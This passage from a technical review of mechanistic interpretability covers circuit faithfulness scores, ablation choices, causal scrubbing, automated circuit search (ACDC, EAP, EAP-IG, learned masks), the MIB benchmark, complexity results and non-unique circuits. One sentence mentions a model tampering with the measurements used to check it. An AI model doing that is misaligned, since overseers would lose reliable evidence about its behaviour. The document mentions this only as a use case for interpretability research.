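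Finally, about two dozen heads, called brakes, lower the score of the label that the model saw most recently. They resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The readers are biased towards recent labels, and the brakes correct for this. Disabling 24 brakes in Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards the last label. Disabling 24 random heads from the same layers raised the margin by 0.22 nats.

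### Why a circuit shouldn't outperform the model

To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and replaced the output of all the others, but only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. The model ran normally at all earlier positions, including the heads that write the keys. The test therefore shows whether the circuit can read the memory, but other experiments have to show how the model builds it.

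They first kept 79 heads, which they estimated preserved about 60% of the margin in Qwen. They then found and added 110 more heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". The enlarged circuit of 189 heads had a higher margin than the intact model. The table gives the margins in nats when the activity of the heads outside the circuit came from another prompt with the same pair of labels. The gap is the difference from the intact model.

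| Heads kept in Qwen | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Gap | Margin, rare words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 0.89 | 2.40 | 1.26 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

A circuit is supposed to reproduce the model, so a margin that is too high is as much a mismatch as one that is too low. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the 189-head circuit is further from the model than the 79-head circuit, and further even than a circuit with no heads. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 189-head circuit clearly favours the right label, while the empty circuit barely distinguishes the two labels. But the 189-head circuit is much more confident than the model, so it must leave out something that makes the model less confident.

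Most of what the circuit leaves out also works against the right answer. The unidentified heads in the later layers do so on balance, since removing them raises the margin. The same can happen in GPT-2 small, where removing the two negative name movers from Wang and colleagues' circuit raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above the whole model's 3.56.

Gao and Gao call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the leftover heads there doesn't reduce the margin. Wang and colleagues' definition is stricter because it applies to every subset *K*, including the empty one, for which completeness is the same as faithfulness. A circuit that clearly overshoots the model therefore fails on the empty subset.

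The match was better on prompts with meaningful labels. Gao and Gao ran each of these prompts twice, once with "animal" and "food" correctly assigned and once with them swapped, and averaged the two margins. This isolates the part of the margin that follows the examples rather than the meaning of the words. In Qwen that part was 2.87 nats, and the 189 heads came within 0.16 of it. But when they replaced the other heads' activity with an average instead of activity from another prompt, the circuit overshot by 0.97.

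### When many weak heads share a function

No single reader is necessary for in-context learning. In Qwen, disabling the most important reader worsened performance by 0.09 nats, and disabling twenty together worsened it by 0.74 nats. Disabling twenty random heads had almost no effect. In Llama, disabling any one head changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, but disabling 24 brake heads together raised it by 1.90 nats.

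Each head has only a small effect on the output. Gao and Gao found that no head in Qwen directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The model uses many more. When they replaced the new sentence with one from the other class, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the answer and 46 for 80%.

This makes it hard to find a minimal circuit in which every part clearly matters. Wang and colleagues' test can reveal a backup head, because a suitable choice of *K* removes the heads it backs up. But the test can't make a weak head look strong if the heads' contributions simply add up, because removing that head then changes the margin by the same small amount whatever else is missing. Gao and Gao didn't run this version of the test, and with a threshold as low as 1%, many of their heads might pass it.

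The readers are also not interchangeable. Disabling seventeen of the twenty lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on rare-word labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four restored only about half of that loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse, so the seventeen must carry some information that the three lack. Gao and Gao therefore describe readers and brakes as populations and test each one as a group against random heads from the same layers. This supports claims about what the group does, but its exact membership depends partly on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

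### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Every score so far depends on what the researcher substitutes for the removed activity. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, changing one methodological choice at a time.

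Wang and colleagues had replaced the activity of whole heads with an average. Replacing it with activity from a single other sentence gave lower scores, and so did ablating heads at every token position instead of only the positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores. Ablating specific connections at specific positions, which best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think this score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different connections.

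The score also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave substantially higher scores, and that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit that matches the model on average can therefore be far off on many individual prompts.

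Scores well above 100% occur elsewhere too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that a feature circuit for one type of ambiguous sentence had a logit difference 3.48 times the full model's. Adding more features brought the score closer to 100%, though not steadily.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit consists of particular connections, the test should keep only those connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common practice of keeping every outgoing connection of each chosen component can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

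Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies between the sentences, such as which name it is, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

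They confirmed this on a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had produced from a known program, without training, so its algorithm was known. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input of a given length. Setting the connection's activity to zero broke the model, but replacing it with the activity from another input changed nothing. Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task. The same ambiguity affects automated searches for circuits, which rely on scores from such tests.

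Gao and Gao ran into this problem. When they replaced the other heads' activity with averages over ordinary text, their circuit did no better than a random set of heads. Using activity from similar prompts gave a useful test, but they first used prompts with the same sentences and a different pair of labels, which helped the circuit. After they corrected this, the 79-head circuit's score on "foo" and "bar" fell from 0.49 nats above the intact model's score to 0.28 nats below it.

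### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which parts belong to a circuit, but they don't check whether the description of what each part computes is correct. A researcher could swap the labels "name mover" and "duplicate-token head" without changing any of the scores. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a method for testing the whole explanation at once. It came from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues also worked.

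The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of calculations and matches each step to a part of the model. If the explanation is right, the model should perform equally well when the researcher replaces a part's activity with its activity on a different input for which that step has the same result. For parts that the explanation leaves out, the replacement activity can come from any input.

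Redwood Research illustrsates this with a model that reads three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D checks whether either condition holds, and the third number and part C don't matter. When the model is processing 5, 6, 7, the algorithm can replace part A's activity with its activity on 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It can't use 8, 0, 4 for part B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. For part C, it can use any input. The algorithm works back from the output and makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the inputs at random. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains after the swaps.

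When researchers call a part unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model could do without it. The method therefore uses activity from real inputs rather than zeros or averages, which can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Performance might then fall for reasons other than missing information.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In their explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When they also specified how the first two heads get their information, the explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance. Specifying the third head's calculation instead gave 84%, and specifying both gave 72%. A more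 detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it can fail in more ways.

The 72% is also less impressive than it seems. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 a model would get by ignoring its input and always giving the same probability. The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and this model's predictions are very confident.

Redwood Research also tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers, using passages of web text where copying an earlier word is likely to help. In this explanation, the key depends only on the previous token, while the query and value depend only on the current one. It recovered 35% of the performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting the heads match up to three consecutive tokens, letting the query and value include information from the first layer, and separately handling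 three heads that attend to repeated tokens. The two-head explanation of the Aunt Sally prompt describes a real mechanism, but it omits most of what makes these heads useful on ordinary text.

A wrong explanation can still pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them a part detects. An explanation can also score too well if it leaves out heads that work against the behaviour, which is how Gao and Gao's circuit outperformed its model. Redwood Research suggest letting an opponent add detail to the explanation wherever this would change the score most, so that the explanation's author has to account for every mechanism that matters.

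Few researchers took up the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later wrote that it is fairly annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. He called the results on the indirect-object circuit mediocre, and said that findings like these led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Another commenter replied that explanations of some toy models, such as networks that do modular arithmetic, had held up well under scrubbing. Shlegeris doubts that anyone will produce a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. He would rather judge work on the insides of models by whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to check it.

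## Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit by hand, using the result of each patching experiment to choose the next. This is slow because there are so many connections to try. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small, 1,041 of them in that circuit. They automated the patching, but people still choose the behaviour, the prompts and the units beforehand, and work out afterwards what each component does.

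### ACDC

The ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) algorithm starts with the whole model and removes edges one at a time. It needs clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold *τ*.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activity.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input, and at each one try the incoming edges in turn.
3. Replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value and run the clean prompts again. Edges dropped earlier stay corrupted.
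4. If this moves the predictions away from the original model's by less than *τ*, drop the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC measures the distance between two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) log(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*)), summed over every possible next token *t*. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. If *G* is the whole model, *H* is what remains of it and *e* is the edge on trial, ACDC drops *e* when

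*D*(*G* ‖ *H*∖*e*) − *D*(*G* ‖ *H*) < *τ*

Keeping the dropped edges corrupted matters when a model has backups. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC drops whichever it tries first and keeps the other, which has become essential. The circuit still works but omits one of the two edges, and the search order determines which.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable in other tests. When Conmy and colleagues scored circuits for the indirect-object task by logit difference, ACDC missed the negative name movers, because removing those heads raises the score. When they used KL divergence instead, ACDC found these heads only at very low thresholds. In small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered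 the circuit perfectly when it replaced activity with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced it with activity from other inputs.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all the edges together. Let *z*ᵤ be the output of component *u* on the clean prompt, *z*′ᵤ its output on the corrupted prompt, and *L* a loss that is low when the model does the task well. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from *u* to *v* is

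Δ*L* ≈ (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥ*L*

The first factor is the change in the activity the edge carries. The second is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the input to *v* changes. If the activity changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every component. The researcher then keeps the edges whose estimates are furthest from zero.

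This estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from the clean activity to the corrupted activity. Syed and colleagues compared it with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores were only weakly related (*R*² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice the true effects. Even so, EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A search only has to rank the edges, so it can still work when the estimates are uniformly too large. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone.

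Flat gradients are a more serious problem. Suppose an edge carries a single number *z*, and the loss is −min(*z*, 1), so raising *z* lowers the loss only until *z* reaches 1. If *z* is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge raises the loss from −1 to 0, an effect of 1. But the gradient at *z* = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero and leaves it out. EAP can't use KL divergence as its loss, because the divergence is at its minimum in the intact model and every gradient is zero there.

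Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, a technique that researchers had already used to find which words in a prompt matter. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients:

Δ*L* ≈ (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ)ᵀ (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*L*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′))

Here *x* and *x*′ are the initial token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and *k* runs from 1 to *m*. Hanna and colleagues used *m* = 5. If *z* in the example changes in proportion to the blend, its five values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two and zero at the rest, so its average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change in activity, −2, gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

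They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and sometimes far more so. On one task, continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges failed completely because too many of their components had no connection back to the input. The other methods all gave a high score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, which this task needs. But on the indirect-object task, circuits based on real patching soon recovered more than 80% of the logit difference, and both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%.

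These results also cast doubt on judging a search by how many components its circuits share with hand-found ones. EAP did well on that measure and still produced unfaithful circuits. Hanna and colleagues found the same problem when they compared circuits for different tasks. The circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a component overlap of 0.58, yet the category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on capitals and the capitals circuit only 20% of the performance on categories. Overlap counts every component equally, although a circuit can fail because a single important edge is missing.

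### Learning a mask

Another family of methods adjusts all the edges together. Each edge *e* gets a number *i*ₑ between 0 and 1, and component *v* receives

Σᵤ [*i*ₑ *z*ᵤ + (1 − *i*ₑ) *z*′ᵤ]

An edge set to 1 carries its clean activity, and an edge set to 0 carries its corrupted activity. These numbers together are called a mask. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts the mask while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimises the difference between the circuit's predictions and the model's, plus a penalty for each edge the mask keeps. Rounding every number to 0 or 1 then gives a circuit, and a larger penalty makes that circuit smaller.

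Conmy and colleagues adapted Subnetwork Probing, an earlier method of this type that learns a mask over components. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, learns a mask over edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues place it in the same family.

Because a mask changes many edges at once, training can reveal that two edges matter only in combination. The same flexibility can produce a circuit that the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by running their searches on "reset" networks, which had lost the ability to repeat sequences. All the methods matched the trained network's predictions much better than the reset networks', as they should. But Subnetwork Probing also had some success on the reset networks, especially when it replaced activity with zeros, so Conmy and colleagues judged it somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

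### Counting edges and passes

GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads and an MLP layer in each of its 12 layers, shows how much these methods differ in the computation they need. A head reads the residual stream separately for its query, its key and its value (the information it copies), so each earlier component has three edges to it. A head in the last layer can read from the token vectors, 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLP layers, so it has 144 sources and 432 incoming edges.

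Across all layers, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. The table gives the number of passes for one pair of prompts, including the passes that save the clean and corrupted activity.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | 32,493 | 0 |
| ACDC | Up to 32,493 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 6 | 5 |
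| Learned mask | At least one per training step | One per training step |

With 100 pairs of prompts, ACDC would need about 3.2 million forward passes, while EAP would need 200 forward and 100 backward passes. The gap widens in larger models. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes it needs grows roughly quadratically with the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads has 2.6 times as many components as GPT-2 small and 231,877 edges, about seven times as many. Each pass through it also takes longer. EAP would still need only three passes per pair of prompts.

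### How the methods rank

For years, researchers chose their own tasks and measures for testing each new method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks: the indirect-object task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set, which for the indirect-object task uses names that don't appear in the public data.

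The benchmark scores the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* the whole model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If *C*ₖ is its circuit with a fraction *k* of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

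A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the method finds components that help with the task. A low CMD (circuit-model distance) means that its circuits behave like the model, so they have to include components that work against the right answer. Circuits can rank differently on the two scores. On the "foo" and "bar" prompts, Gao and Gao's 189-head circuit, which overshot its model, would have an *f* of about 2.3, and their 79-head circuit about 0.6, so the larger circuit would do better on CPR and worse on CMD. CMD is the more relevant score for an explanation that is supposed to leave nothing out.

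Mueller and colleagues found that mask-learning methods and attribution methods, such as EAP and EAP-IG, did best. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that blends the input prompts has the best average, with other attribution methods close behind. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they had designed, so that they could check searches against a known answer.

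The benchmark became the basis of a competition later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several search methods was particularly effective, as was filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

These rankings depend more on how methods perform on large circuits than on small ones. Both scores are integrals over the fraction of edges, so circuits with more than a tenth of the model's edges account for 90% of the range. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, since larger ones are harder to interpret. A method could be much better at finding circuits of that size and still score only slightly higher on the benchmark.

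A good score also does not show that the circuit is complete or that it is a single mechanism. Hanna and colleagues wanted to test for completeness but found that it would take too much computation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks that a model performs in different ways, and the search returned one circuit that was faithful to both.

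### How hard the search is in principle

All of these methods take shortcuts and may miss the best circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any fast method could be guaranteed to find it. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a unit. One of their queries is to find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on an input *x* when all other neurons are set to zero.

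An algorithm counts as fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

| Query | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most *u* neurons that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (thought to be harder) |
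| Find at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most *u* neurons to patch so that other inputs give a chosen input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the circuits that reproduce the output | #P-complete (hard) | #P-hard |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron it can't lose | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Polynomial time | Open |

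The last column concerns exhaustive explanations, meaning those that cover every input. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it on one input, but checking it on all inputs requires showing that it never disagrees with the network, which is itself a hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on one dataset and fail on another.

Most of their proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into a question about a network. One such problem is to find *k* people in a group who all know one another. The corresponding network has an input neuron for each person and a hidden neuron for each pair of acquaintances, which is active only if both people's inputs are on. The output neuron is active if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 hidden neurons are. The question is whether, starting with every input on, there are *k* inputs that guarantee this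 output whatever happens to the others. *k* inputs can guarantee it only if the *k* people they represent all know one another, so a fast method for finding such inputs would also solve the original problem. This proof concerns inputs, but Adolfi and colleagues use the same technique for circuits.

One of the tractable queries is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output, but may also contain unnecessary neurons. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal is quasi-minimal, because removing that neuron changed the output. This takes at most one run per neuron, provided the output does change at some point.

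Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Since it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the harder problem of finding a minimal one. For example, suppose one edge raises the right answer's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing either edge changes the predictions, so ACDC may keep both, although removing them together would change nothing. These edges are superfluous to a researcher looking for the smallest circuit, but one who wants to know everything the model does would want to keep them.

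To test for backups, a researcher can check whether the output survives the removal of any *k* neurons from a set *H*. This is hard in general, but for given inputs the computing time grows steeply only with the size of *H*, so the test is practical for small sets. Even then, the number of subsets rises quickly, as it did for the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit.

### What the hardness results depend on

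NP-hardness rules out a fast exact algorithm only if P, the class of problems that fast algorithms can solve, differs from NP. Most theorists believe it does, but no one has proved it. Under this and similar assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also show that, for several of the hard queries, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the best possible size.

They also considered algorithms that are slow only when some particular quantity is large, such as the number of layers or the size of the circuit. For the hard circuit-finding queries in the table, they show that limiting many such quantities doesn't help, assuming that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ, which is also unproven.

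Part of the case for that assumption relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was recently refuted. ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables, where *c* is some positive constant. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. If ETH had been true, FPT and W[1] would have to differ. OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation, which one of the company's AI models discovered.

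Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the failure of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) doesn't make its consequences false. Adolfi and colleagues base their hardness results on two of those consequences, P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], so the results depend on these conjectures rather than on ETH itself. But any claim that finding a minimal circuit must take exponential time would need something like ETH, and has lost that support, because NP-hardness alone leaves room for algorithms slower than polynomial and faster than exponential.

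The refutation doesn't make circuits easier to find in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating queries about given inputs into logical formulas, for which good solvers already exist, but Fortnow notes that such translations can add so many variables that the new algorithm offers no advantage. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

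All these hardness results describe the worst case. No fast method works on every network, but the proofs rely on networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and trained networks might have circuits that are much easier to find. The queries also require the circuit to match the model's output exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a circuit that recovers most of the performance. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether accepting an approximate match would make the search easier.

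The failures of existing searches are only weak evidence that trained networks are not an easy case for circuit finding. These searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary, but some of these failures come from a method's own approximations. On the same trained network, EAP-IG found a faithful circuit for several tasks where EAP did not.

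## Whether a task has one circuit, and whether it holds on new inputs

Each of these search methods returns a single circuit for a set of prompts, and researchers tend to call it "the circuit" for the task. The name implies that no other set of parts would do as well. ACDC gives some reason to doubt this, since the order in which it checks edges can determine which of two interchangeable edges it keeps.

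In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compared six published circuits with an ideal one. An ideal circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms it. When the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. Each edge in the circuit should matter more than the irrelevant edges that Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues added for comparison. Two circuits in networks compiled from known programs met all these conditions, and the induction circuit in a small transformer failed only the comparison with the full model. The two circuits in GPT-2 small, for the indirect-object task and for completing a date with a larger number, met none of them. The date circuit could lose about half its edges and stay just as faithful.

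Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But removing them left information about the task in the rest of the model, where another circuit might be using it.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can list every possible circuit instead of searching for one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning logic gates such as AND and OR to its neurons. On average, about 536 different assignments fitted a circuit's activity perfectly.

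They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two ways of computing XOR:

- (*A* OR *B*) AND NOT (*A* AND *B*)
- (*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*)

For each algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced a group's activity with its activity on another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for every algorithm, so even this demanding causal test couldn't show which algorithm the network uses.

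When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. But the last few layers of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits as zero or one had 3,209 valid circuits.

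These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. The test was also lenient, since it checked only whether a circuit gave the right output by itself. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every internal state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

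In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small that share few edges. They learned a mask over the model's edges to get the first circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They had 96 edges in common, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

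Repeated searches found 20 circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 small leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet it reduces the model's accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing. The second circuit works when everything else is off, but most of it doesn't help when the first is missing and the rest of the model is running. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model contains two complete copies of the mechanism. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal broke the model, so the drop in accuracy is partly a product of the method.

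A circuit may do the task in a way the full model doesn't. Chen and colleagues found one with just three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head, then to the output. That head is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which lower the score of any name they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, the head gets no information about where to attend, so it must attend equally to every word. The circuit probably gets the right answer because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more. In the intact model, removing any one of these edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

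How much two circuits differ also depends on how closely the search requires them to match the model. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning and required a circuit only to choose correctly between the two names, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of the edges found in either one. When they required a circuit to match the model's predictions for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. A stricter test therefore removes some of the ambiguity, but far from all of it.

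### Backup behaviour

Chen and colleagues distinguish these alternative circuits from backups, which hide a component's importance by taking over when a researcher removes it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a language model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They compared two ways of measuring how much a layer matters. The direct effect, *D*, is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the answer. The total effect, *T*, is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output and let all the later layers respond. If the later layers restore an amount *R*, then

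*T* = *D* − *R*

For most prompts and layers, *T* was smaller than *D*. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also removes information that later layers might use. The 70% compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite comes from the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. If a layer there adds 2 to the answer's logit, removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.6.

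Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less when the score was already reduced.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The model in this experiment was trained without dropout and still compensated when layers were removed. It is unclear why, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that can compensate.

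Compensation also distorts the results of automated searches that rank components by the effect of removing them. Measuring each component's direct effect avoids this problem, but it misses both the backups and the components that act through later layers.

### Circuits for common and rare words

Even with a fixed task and method, swapping in equivalent examples, or adding or removing a few, can produce a substantially different circuit (*Certified Circuits*, 2026). Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated whether such differences mean the model is doing something different.

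Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task much like the random-token test for induction heads. The model reads five words, a sixth that it will have to copy, ten distracting words, and then the first five again. All the words in a prompt are about equally common in the model's training text. Four conditions covered different frequency bands, from rare to common, and a fifth mixed them. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

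The circuits looked specialised when judged by their edges. Two circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than two for different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. But in the largest model, even circuits for the same band overlapped by only 38.5% on average.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the improvement on every band. Specialised edges should help mainly with their own band. The last column of the table gives the improvement on other bands as a share of the improvement on the band the edges came from.

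| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by edges common to all five | Improvement that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 71% | 81% |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 67% | 93% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 53% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 14% | 97% |

The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to recover the circuits' performance, especially in the largest model. But the larger set of edges that ACDC selected in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of that performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several routes for the same information and that small differences between prompts determine which routes ACDC keeps.

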